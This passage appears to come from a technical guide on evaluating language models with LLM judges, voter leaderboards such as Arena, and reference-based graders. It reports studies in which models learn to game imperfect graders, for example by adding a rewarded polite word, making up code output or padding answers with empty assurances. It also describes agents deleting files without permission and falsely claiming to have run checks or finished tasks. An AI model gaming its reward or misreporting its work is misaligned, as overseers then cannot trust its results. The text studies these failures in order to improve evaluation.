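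Turning off reasoning limits the result considerably. Nobody would normally use a model this way on school mathematics, and current models solve nearly all such problems. Zhou argues that any model has tasks on which it is right only 20% of the time, and that turning off reasoning conveniently reproduces that situation. But a model that fails because it could not reason may make different mistakes from one that reasons at length and still fails. Mistakes made after long reasoning may be harder to spot, or they may be easier to spot because the judge has more working to check.

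The programming experiment partly addresses this concern. Qwen3-1.7B reasoned normally there and still solved only about 30% of the problems. Selection produced a large gap, so the effect does not depend on suppressed reasoning. However, that experiment involved no training, and Zhou did not train a model that reasoned normally on problems it mostly got wrong, the most important case for current systems.

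The effect also varied between runs. When Zhou repeated the training with Gemma 3 12B, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, the pass rate did not rise. A developer who audited only one run could have concluded that the judge was safe to train against.

### Self-judged training that works

Other researchers have trained models on their own judgments and obtained large, real gains. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained the base version of the same 4-billion-parameter model, also on GSM8K, but let it write out its reasoning. The reward was the probability that the model answered "Yes" when asked whether its solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on the true answers.

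The two experiments also differ in starting model and training method, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference. It is still a likely cause, because a model that can already solve most of the problems can also recognise most correct solutions.

When Rentschler and Roberts continued training for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and full of empty assurances that the answer was right. Averaging the verdicts of four different models did not prevent the collapse, but giving the judge the true answer for just 1% of the prompts largely did, so even a small number of labels seems well worth collecting.

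Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, found that the judge's instructions can determine whether a model learns to exploit the judge. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With the most explicit of four judging prompts, the model improved by about 20%, as much as it did when a program checked the answers. With the other three prompts, it learned to get wrong answers accepted.

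Checking a Countdown answer is much easier than finding one, and the judge saw only the final expression, so no explanation could sway it. Integration answers are also easier to check than to find. With GPT-4o as the judge, a model went from 50% to 67% on problems from the qualifying exam for a university integration contest, although GPT-4o scored only 42%. A judge can therefore be useful to a model that is better at the task, although the exam has only 20 questions.

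Another approach rewards each answer that matches the most common answer among the model's own samples. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 for training on true answers. However, when they scored the model's most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem, the gain was 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 for training on true answers. Rewarding the most common answer had mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more consistently.

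Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of training with imperfect graders. They found that rewards generated by the model itself can help on small sets of questions but tend to collapse in long training runs. In one run based on majority votes, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

They also point out that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. One of those studies raised a Qwen model's score on the same 500 mathematics problems by 21.4 points using random rewards, compared with 29.1 using rewards based on the true answers. When a Qwen model improves by training on its own judgments, the quality of those judgments may therefore explain little of the gain. Including a run with random rewards in the audit would show how much of the gain it explains.

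### Random errors and errors a model can trigger

Some graders with high error rates still train models well, and others with low initial error rates ruin them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the outcome depends mainly on whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. They start from the case where it cannot, using a quantity called Youden's index:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

J equals TPR − FPR. A perfect grader has J = 1, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has J = 0.

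A common training method, group relative policy optimisation, samples several answers to a question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose a share *c* of the answers is correct and the grader's errors are random, so that they depend on nothing except whether an answer is right. The expected reward is TPR for a correct answer and FPR for a wrong one, and the group's average is FPR + *Jc*. Subtracting the average leaves:

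- for a correct answer, *J*(1 − *c*)
- for a wrong answer, −*Jc*

A perfect grader would give 1 − *c* and −*c*. Random errors therefore shrink the training signal by a factor of J without changing its direction. With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.3, the signal is half as strong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that in a simplified model of training, accuracy rises if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and falls if it is negative.

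Experimental results are broadly consistent with this. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a Qwen model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so the formula's prediction isn't guaranteed to hold. Slower learning also means lower final accuracy if the training budget is fixed.

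Wilson and colleagues explain why it matters whether errors are random. Each training step adds up the changes from a batch of *B* questions. Random errors push the model in unrelated directions, so their total grows only in proportion to √*B*, while the correct signal grows in proportion to *B*. Errors that follow a common rule push the model in the same direction, so their total also grows in proportion to *B*, and a larger batch does not remove them.

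They tested this by reversing 20% of the rewards in two ways and measuring the cosine of the angle between each resulting update and the correct one. The cosine is 1 when the directions match. Random reversals gave an estimated cosine of 1.01, which is 1 within sampling error. When they reversed the same share according to length, penalising the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the cosine was 0.29. When they reversed 31% this way, the cosine was negative, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

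Zhou's judge had a J of 0.31 before the model was trained against it. J then fell to 0.06, because the model could change its answers to trigger more of the judge's errors. If those errors had been random, the model's accuracy should have risen slowly.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, created such errors deliberately. They trained small models on decimal sums using an exact check with one fault added at a time:

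| Fault in the check | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain polite word | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer naming a certain programming language | Accuracy collapses |

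Gupta and Joshi report that one model's final accuracy was 85.6% with a perfect grader, 64.3% with a grader that rewarded a polite word, and 0.6% with one that rewarded a programming language. In the polite-word case, the model added the word to otherwise normal working. Once nearly every answer earned the reward, it had nothing left to learn from. In the programming-language case, it began writing code and making up the output, so training rewarded a habit that produced wrong answers.

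False rejections do less damage than false acceptances because a model can learn to avoid them and still has to answer correctly to earn the reward. False acceptances let it earn the reward with wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues found that training could end in complete collapse even when the initial false positive rate was very low, so a test before training cannot rule out collapse. In other studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, LLM judges rewarded near-empty outputs, and models learned to produce them.

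A model does not always find or exploit the grader's errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports on training with weak unit tests that pass some faulty programs. The share of undeserved rewards did not grow in any of three model families, and Gupta and Joshi note that accuracy on separate tests was unaffected. Close to half of the undeserved reward still went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks the researchers could identify in advance by inspecting the code. Fixing the tests for those tasks would be an easy improvement.

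### Revising answers on a judge's feedback

Many systems use a judge's feedback to revise an answer without training a model. Kumar and colleagues found that this can also make answers worse. They used IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length or format. A judge that received only the response listed its faults, the model revised the response, and the program checked the result.

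The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70% when the model revised its response using the feedback. It rose to 87% when Kumar and colleagues simply told the model to revise, and to 90% when they gave it a perfect list of the unmet requirements. The model had the original instruction in every case, so the feedback itself caused the harm. With the feedback, the model fixed 90 requirements but broke 331, compared with 98 fixed and 56 broken when it was only told to revise.

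Here the damage came from false complaints rather than false approvals. Of the 331 broken requirements, the judge had wrongly reported 185 as unmet, and the other 146 were side effects of other edits. Repeating the process for three rounds on a subset of 300 responses lowered the share of requirements met from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

A judge with no access to the instruction is an extreme case, so Kumar and colleagues also tried one that received the user's request without the requirements, as if those were in a separate system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points.

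Results on other tasks were less clear. On question answering, the blind judge's feedback reduced accuracy from 77% to 73%, about the same as telling the model to revise, which gave 74%. On GSM8K, the blind judge's feedback reduced accuracy from 88% to 85%, but telling the model to revise without giving a reason reduced it to 69%, probably because the instruction implied that the answer was wrong and the model changed many correct ones. A developer who adds a revision step should therefore compare the revised answers with both the original answers and those produced by a plain request to revise, using a check that the judge does not control.

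## Reading a leaderboard built on votes or judges

Most people see these scores on a leaderboard, which shows a model's rank but not the answers behind it. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as a Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one.

### From votes to ranks

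Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the one behind the training loss for reward models. Here each model has one strength, β, instead of a separate score for each answer, and the probability that a voter prefers model A's answer to model B's is

P(A preferred) = σ(β_A − β_B).

A logistic regression finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes. It can rank two models that voters never compared directly, because voters compared both with other models. The site then rescales the strengths to resemble chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and a 2-point lead means 50.3%.

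Small leads are common at the top. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese technology site, put Claude Fable 5 first on the text board in early September with 1507 ± 5 points. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 ± 4. The whole top ten lay within about 15 points, so the leader would win about 52% of votes against the tenth model. The digest counts gaps within the margin of error as ties.

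Those margins cover only random variation in which prompts and voters were sampled. Ten times the Opus model's 72,099 votes would cut its margin to just over 1 point, but would not make voters better at noticing a false date.

Voters do have one advantage over other graders. As Miroyan, Wu and colleagues point out in *Search Arena* (2025), only the person who wrote a prompt knows what it was for. That person can judge whether an answer suits the purpose, reads easily or has an irritating tone, and can run a short program to see if it works. Facts are harder to check, because a voter who didn't already know the answer would have to look up the claims in both replies, for no reward. Some voters probably do this, but a vote records only the choice, so careful and careless voters count equally.

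Arena began to address this in July 2026 by launching a leaderboard that ranks models by the factual accuracy of their responses as well as by preference. Anyone who quotes an Arena rank should say whether it accounts for factual accuracy.

### Holding style equal

Style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced in August 2024, adds measurements of each answer's style to the regression. LMSYS was the research group behind the site at the time. The formula becomes

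P(A preferred) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄).

The four *z* terms compare the two answers' length, headers, bold text and lists. Each starts as a relative difference,

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B),

which the method then rescales so that the four are comparable. Before rescaling, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The regression estimates how much each feature sways voters (the γ values) together with the models' strengths. The style-controlled board ranks models by β alone, which amounts to asking who would win if both answers had the same style.

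Suppose voters compare models A and B 1,000 times. In 200 comparisons the answers are equally long, and A wins 120 of them. In the other 800, B's answer is longer by one unit of *z*, and A wins only 360. A has won 480 votes out of 1,000, so the plain regression gives

β_A − β_B = ln(0.48 / 0.52) = −0.08,

and B leads by 14 points. With length in the regression, the equal-length votes put the gap between the models at ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41. In the other 800 votes, the gap minus γ has to equal ln(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.20, which makes γ about 0.61. At equal length, then, A leads by 70 points.

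On the real leaderboard, each γ is estimated from the votes on all the models together. The correction for a model that almost always gives long answers therefore depends mainly on how length affected votes on other models.

LMSYS estimated γ at 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling gives each *z* a standard deviation of 1, then between two otherwise equal models, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of votes. A model that always had this advantage would gain about 43 points, nearly three times the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026.

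The adjustment moved some models a long way:

| Model | Overall rank, before → after | Rank on hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

A model's adjusted rank also depends on which style features are controlled for. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th overall, while controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th. Long answers tend to have more formatting, so if the regression includes only one of these features, the estimated effect of that feature includes some of the effect of the other.

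The adjustment removes only the effects of style features that someone has measured. It doesn't check facts, so an answer that cites an invented court ruling in a plain sentence of ordinary length keeps all its votes. The adjustment can also penalise good answers. If B's answers in the example were longer because they included necessary steps that A left out, B deserved many of those votes. LMSYS acknowledges that a step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better. It hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting.

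### When a model casts the votes

AlpacaEval is a leaderboard that uses an LLM judge instead of voters. In one version, GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed set of baseline answers, also from GPT-4 Turbo. A model's score was its win rate against the baseline. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) set out to fix this version in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*.

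"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" showed that adding one sentence to the prompt could change a model's AlpacaEval win rate by making its answers shorter or longer. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own normal answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Claude 2.1 scored 24.4% when asked for detail, well above the 15.8% that a June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored with an ordinary prompt.

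Their correction predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

P(model preferred) = σ(model term + φ · tanh(*d* / *s*) + instruction term).

Here *d* is the difference in length, *s* is its standard deviation and φ measures how much length influences the judge's preference. The tanh function flattens out, so a very long answer gains little more than a long one. The instruction term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions. Setting *d* to zero gives the length-controlled win rate.

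After the correction, the baseline model's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed prompts. The June 2023 GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places.

A developer could try to exploit the correction by cutting short a model's weak answers. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and raise the model's score based on answers it never wrote. Dubois and colleagues limited this by penalising large values of φ.

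Correcting AlpacaEval for answer length raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant. This suggests that the judge became better at predicting voters' preferences, but it is weak evidence that the judge or the voters were right, since voters also favour longer answers.

Equalising length also does not stop a judge from favouring its own writing. In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than humans did. A leaderboard that uses an LLM judge should at least name it, so that readers can discount the scores of related models.

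### Tone, emoji and Llama 4 Maverick

Tone also influences voters, though it is harder to measure than length or formatting. Arena later added "sentiment control", which counts emoji and has a language model sort each chatbot's tone into five classes from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%.

Answers with a neutral tone lost to every other class except negative. The classifier's instructions describe a neutral tone as calm, factual and straightforward, which is how many people would want a medical question answered. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. As with length, these are correlations, and a cheerful answer may also be better in other ways.

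Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking after this adjustment, while Claude 3.7 rose. In April 2025, Meta had put that experimental version, tuned for conversation, on the leaderboard but released a different version to the public, so people who downloaded Llama 4 Maverick because of its rank did not get the model that was ranked.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranked the public version 37th of 38 models on scientific questions. That rank doesn't measure how much the tuning helped, because the questions are different and SciArena removes most formatting before anyone votes. But it is a good reason to check that the name and version on a leaderboard exactly match those of the model on offer.

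A developer who tests several versions privately and publishes only the best one also gains from luck. Among ten equally good versions, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. If the margin of error is ±5 points, luck adds about 4 points. If it is ±15, as it might be for a new model with few votes, luck adds about 12, which is most of the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026. The developer also learns what voters like from private testing, and more votes will not remove that advantage.

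### Citations and who votes

Citations are a more direct test of voters than bold type, because a voter can open them. In spring 2025, Miroyan and colleagues collected 12,652 votes from visitors to the site, which was open to anyone, on answers from models with web search. They added citations to the same kind of regression that LMSYS used for style. For about 800 conversations, they also used a language model to check whether the page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant.

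Supporting citations raised preference (coefficient 0.29), and irrelevant ones raised it almost as much (0.27). Some of the irrelevant citations linked to pages on a loosely related subject, and others accompanied claims that went slightly beyond the page's content. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. A null result from 800 conversations is weak evidence, but there is no sign that voters noticed the contradictions.

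Zhao and colleagues got a different result when the voters were researchers. Their initial group was 102 people, each with at least two peer-reviewed papers, who had an hour of training before voting on answers to questions about scientific literature.

| Coefficient in the regression | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
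| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (combined with contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | −0.154 (combined with irrelevant) |

The researchers favoured answers whose citations supported the claims, marked down those whose citations did not, and cared less about length. When a second expert in a similar field judged the same answers, the two experts agreed 82% of the time. Miroyan and colleagues compared their public voters with experts on 100 examples and found 68% agreement, excluding ties.

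Expertise is the most likely reason for the difference, though the two sites also work differently. SciArena gives both models the same retrieved papers and asks for plain text, which leaves voters less style to respond to. The sites also used different language models to label the citations.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 12,249 of the SciArena votes, controlling for which models wrote the answers and how much their content differed. An answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win if it drew on a wider range of sources (by one standard deviation), but 3.5 points less likely if it had more citations in total. Length no longer had a significant effect. The voters seem to have disliked answers that cited the same few papers repeatedly.

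Hou and colleagues also had four LLM judges compare the same answers without access to the cited papers, so the judges could not check whether any source supported its claim. They still favoured a wide range of sources more strongly than the researchers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. Two of the judges also strongly preferred longer answers.

A panel of LLM judges would be a poor replacement for expert voters. Zhao and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,000 expert votes, and the best, o3, picked the expert's choice only 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

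For specialist work, votes from people in the field are worth much more than the same number from the public, but they are still opinions. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 133 votes from the wider research community and judged 9% of them to be wrong.

### Counting false claims of success

A ranking can also count specific failures instead of preferences. On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions with agents. The failures included deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks that never happened. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report on the company's latest funding round, lists three kinds of behaviour that the index covers: taking actions the user did not ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have finished a task, which Arena calls "deceptive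 completion".

Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Counting deceptive completion is better than asking which answer people liked, because an agent that lies convincingly about its work could win a vote. But the count is only as accurate as the method for detecting false claims. The LLM judges in Advani's study of customer-service agents missed most false successes when they had only the transcript, so a reader should look for evidence from the files or systems the agent was supposed to change.

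According to the same funding report, Arena sells evaluation services to AI developers and ranks some of their models. This is another reason to want its data and methods to be public, though it doesn't mean the rankings are wrong.

### Leaderboards with a checker

A leaderboard that compares results with the truth can still publish wrong numbers. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recomputed the results of two well-maintained leaderboards from their published records.

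The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tests models with different scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. On the 41 airline customer-service tasks from tau-bench whose correct solution reads or changes the database, a general-purpose scaffold scored 13 percentage points lower across nine models than one built for the benchmark. Anyone reading that figure would have concluded that a general-purpose agent is much less accurate.

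Most of that gap came from conversations that the checker never graded. Tau-bench checks the database only when the agent hands the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general-purpose scaffold often sent a closing message and quit before either happened, and HAL stored those runs as failures. The checker had scored only 51% of the general-purpose scaffold's runs, compared with 98% of the specialised scaffold's.

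When Liu graded the missing runs by the benchmark's own rule, the general-purpose scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the two scaffolds tied overall. Many of the newly passed tasks required no change to the database, so an agent could pass by leaving it alone, but the same was true for the other scaffold. On tasks that did require a change, accuracy rose from 28% to 33%, and in all 23 newly passed runs the agent had made the required change. The evidence is weaker for individual models, since the order of the two scaffolds changed for only one of the nine.

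HAL's cost figures had a separate fault. In 70 of 134 runs, the software counted every model call twice. The board listed one Claude Opus 4.1 run at $149.98, when it had cost $74.99. Both prices are plausible for fifty tasks. Because the fault affected only some rows, it also distorted cost comparisons.

The records of what agents did were also unreliable. The tau-bench checker carries out the right actions itself to work out the correct final state, and HAL saved those actions in the agent's list of actions. This affected 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the complete correct sequence. An LLM judge that read one of these records could easily pass an agent that had done nothing.

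The other leaderboard was tau2-bench's. This successor to tau-bench lets people regrade old runs with newer software. A correct and publicly announced fix to its banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In telecom, the software misread the type of four files and rebuilt the test without the simulated customer's tools. The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points, and the software printed them without reporting an error.

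HAL's maintainers confirmed the three faults on their board within five weeks and added warnings, including one that the general-purpose scaffold's scores are a lower bound. In early November 2026 the published scores were still unchanged. Liu could find and measure these faults because HAL publishes its records and its tasks have a defined correct outcome. Nobody could do the same for a vote between two answers to an open question, because there is no correct outcome to check the vote against.

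A checker can also work as designed and still be too weak. SWE-bench runs a software project's tests to check whether a model has fixed a real fault in it. Liu cites earlier work which found that some of these tests let wrong fixes pass, and that adding better tests changed the ranking. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of these tasks, but stopped reporting scores on it in early 2026 because of faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training.

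Such exposure is hard to establish from outside. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) assessed the risk for nine HAL configurations, partly by searching the web for 20 tasks from a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified. Two of the researchers independently made 117 judgments about the evidence and agreed on 90 before discussing the rest. A leaderboard that claims its tasks are free of contamination should therefore present its evidence with the claim.

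### What to ask a leaderboard to publish

For a board built on votes or LLM judges, a reader should look for:

- **The voters or judge.** This means who votes, what they know about the subject and whether they could open the sources. If a model does the judging, the board should name it.
- **Ranks with and without style control,** together with the features it covers. A model that drops twelve places, as Grok-2 mini did, owes much of its rank to something other than content, or to content that happens to come with length.
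- **Votes and margins of error** for every model, with ties shown as ties.
- **The exact version of each model,** whether the public can use it, and how many other versions its developer tested privately.
- **Accuracy on questions with known answers,** including how often voters or judges preferred a wrong answer to a right one. Without this, a high rank is evidence of popularity only.

A board that checks results should add:

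- **The share of runs that the checker scored.** "Accuracy 30%, graded 51%" would have warned anyone reading HAL's table.
- **The version of the grading software and tasks** behind each score, with a before-and-after table whenever either changes. Arena revised the signals and definitions for its agent leaderboard on 18 November 2026, so a score from October may not mean the same as one from December.
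- **The records of each run,** marked to show whether the agent, the simulated user or the checker took each action.
- **Corrections inside the downloadable data.** A warning on a web page does not reach someone who downloaded the records a month earlier.

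## Building a grader that compares answers with a reference

When a question has one right answer, a pipeline can compare each response with a reference instead of relying on how the response reads. Whoever builds the grader has to obtain and check the references, then choose the cheapest comparison method whose mistakes are acceptable for the task. Every method makes mistakes, and most tend to err in one direction, either accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones.

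### Getting a reference and checking it

GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 by hand and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent, which they report as 35%, though 15 of 40 is 37.5%. In one, the task is to find the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference uses the right formula but drops a minus sign, so it gives an area of 0 instead of 3 and wrongly describes the three points as lying on a line.

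A grader that treated all 40 reference answers as correct could score a flawless model as low as 62.5%. It would also give credit to any model that dropped the same minus sign as the reference.

Other widely used collections have similar faults. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, are wrong. They also cite a study that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query questions. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) audited the reference lists for 52 factual questions and found that 11 were partly wrong and three could not be settled. The reference for one question, about where a river begins and ends, gave only the end.

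Krumdick and colleagues measured how much such faults matter by changing the reference and nothing else. These kappas, from the 2025 version of their paper, cover questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly:

| Reference in the judge's prompt | Agreement with human markers (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, confirmed correct by people | 0.61 |
| The reference for a different question | 0.50 |
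| None | 0.46 |
| The expert's reference, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

A subtly wrong reference harmed grading far more than an irrelevant one or none at all. The judges mostly followed it and rejected correct answers, though in a few cases a judge identified the mistake and graded correctly.

The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant, so a model can draft the references as long as a person checks them. That should cost much less than having experts write them. The model that drafts them should not be one of the models under test, because judges graded their own answers more leniently when they used references they had written themselves.

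When grading single answers, the small Qwen 2.5 7B with human-written references also beat GPT-4o with references it had written itself (kappa of 0.63 against 0.52). GPT-4o did better when the judges had to choose between two answers (0.64 against 0.56), so a small judge with good references is not always the better choice.

People building a grader can check its references by having a second person work out each answer without seeing the first, then settling any differences. They can then run several strong models on the questions and recheck every reference where most of the models give the same conflicting answer. This takes little effort and finds slips such as lost minus signs, but it misses any mistake the models share with the reference. References for facts that change, such as who holds an office, also need a date.

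### Exact match and rules

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference, usually after capitalization and punctuation are standardized. It almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects many correct ones. Feng and colleagues tried it on 141 short answers that people had judged. It accepted none of the 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones, or 42%. Accepting any answer that contained the reference cut the false rejections to 19 but let through two wrong answers.

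False rejections can lead to bad decisions even when nobody is ranking models. Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to choose how to adjust the confidence two models stated in their answers. The chosen adjustments clearly improved on the raw confidence when judged by exact match, but were worse than it when judged by human labels. After the adjustments, a system that withheld answers below 80% confidence would have given 57 fewer correct answers per 100 and only 8 fewer wrong ones. On a second set of questions, the harm was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

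Rule-based checkers extract the final answer from a response and test whether it is equivalent to the reference, so that "1/2" can match "0.5". Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which such checkers had a precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) of at least 99%. The checkers' recall (the TPR) averaged 0.86 to 0.93 in mathematics but fell to between 0.35 and 0.58 on general science questions. A model that answered 80% of those science questions correctly would score roughly 28% to 46%.

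In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and these had usually been rejected because of a difference in language, formatting or notation. Another audit tested four configurations of popular mathematics checkers on the same set of answers, all equal in value to the reference but written differently. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, as a tolerance of one part in 10,000 would allow. That tolerance is harmless for a measured length but wrong for a count.

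False rejections can also reverse a ranking, as Fiedler's biology results did, if one model regularly writes its answers in a form the rules don't accept. Before using a checker, evaluators should test which answers it accepts, using 50 or so correct answers in the formats each model actually produces and some near misses. Telling every model to put its final answer in a fixed format removes much of the problem. Evaluators should then count answers that don't follow the format separately from wrong ones.

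Answers that a rule accepts are nearly always correct, so another option is to send only the answers it rejects to an LLM judge. In two studies that Gupta and Joshi cite, training on rewards from this combination raised models' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. The combination increased the time per training step by 6% in one study and the training time by 25.7% in the other.

The combination has a cost that is easy to overlook. If the two graders make their errors independently, the combined false negative rate (FNR) and FPR are

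FNR = FNR(rules) × FNR(judge)

FPR = FPR(rules) + (1 − FPR(rules)) × FPR(judge).

In one test on 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If the judge rechecked every answer the rules rejected, the combined grader would reject only about 1.7% of correct answers, but it would accept 33.6% of wrong ones because every wrong answer would reach the judge. The second grader therefore has to be strict, and the share of wrong answers it accepts is the number to measure before adding it.

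### Tests and proof checkers

For code, the reference is usually a set of tests. A test suite tends to err in the opposite direction from a rule-based checker, because it accepts any program whose bugs the tests don't trigger. When researchers gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, the measured success rates of some models fell by as much as 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts each model had.

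Tests also miss faults in larger projects. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated attacker that searched for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. With repeated attempts, it found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

Adding tests can also cause a grader to reject correct programs. The original tests for MBPP, another set of programming exercises, accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that an extended set rejected, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong. In one attempt to repair weak test suites with tests written by language models, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Running each new test against the reference solution catches this defect, and running it against a few programs with known bugs shows whether it detects any of them.

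Proof-checking software such as Lean verifies each step of a formal proof, so it rejects an argument that reads well but is invalid. It doesn't check whether the formal statement being proved matches the intended problem. For example, if someone formalises a problem with two contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will correctly accept a worthless proof.

Gupta and Joshi summarise an audit that reported 4,833 possible faults in five formal benchmarks and proved 398 of them mechanically. Some statements were vacuous, which inflates scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowers them. Translating answers from ordinary language into formal statements adds another risk. One pipeline, in which a model translated each answer and then proved the resulting statement, reached a precision of 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong even though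 Lean had checked the proofs. Someone who knows the subject should read the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

### Giving an LLM judge the reference

Many questions have one right answer that people can phrase in dozens of ways, so counting the words an answer shares with the reference is a poor way to grade it. Krumdick and colleagues used similarity to the reference to choose the correct answer from a pair, and the best word-overlap measure reached a kappa of 0.26. Text-embedding models, which compare meanings numerically, reached at most 0.38. LLM judges given the same references ranged from 0.50 to 0.87.

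*Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) was an early test of the method. Three judges received the question, the reference and a model's answer, and their verdicts were compared with the majority view of three graduate students. Kappa reached 0.93 on TriviaQA, where the references are short facts, but at most 0.78 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The judges' majority verdict on TruthfulQA was also stricter than the students'. The students agreed with each other less often on TruthfulQA too, so part of the drop reflects harder questions. The test used only 100 questions from each collection.

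*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) is a more recent, large-scale example of this design. Its benchmark has sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with a verified answer and a worked solution. Thirty-eight models answered several versions of every problem, and Grok 4.3, the judge, graded the 45,402 usable responses. Only the judge had the answers and solutions. When a version asked for an explanation, the judge gave separate marks for whether the final answer was correct, whether the response explained its answer, whether the reasoning matched the solution, and whether the answer followed from the reasoning.

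Half of the versions contained an irrelevant passage. Here is what it did to the responses that were supposed to include an explanation:

| Share of responses | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matches the solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Contains an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |

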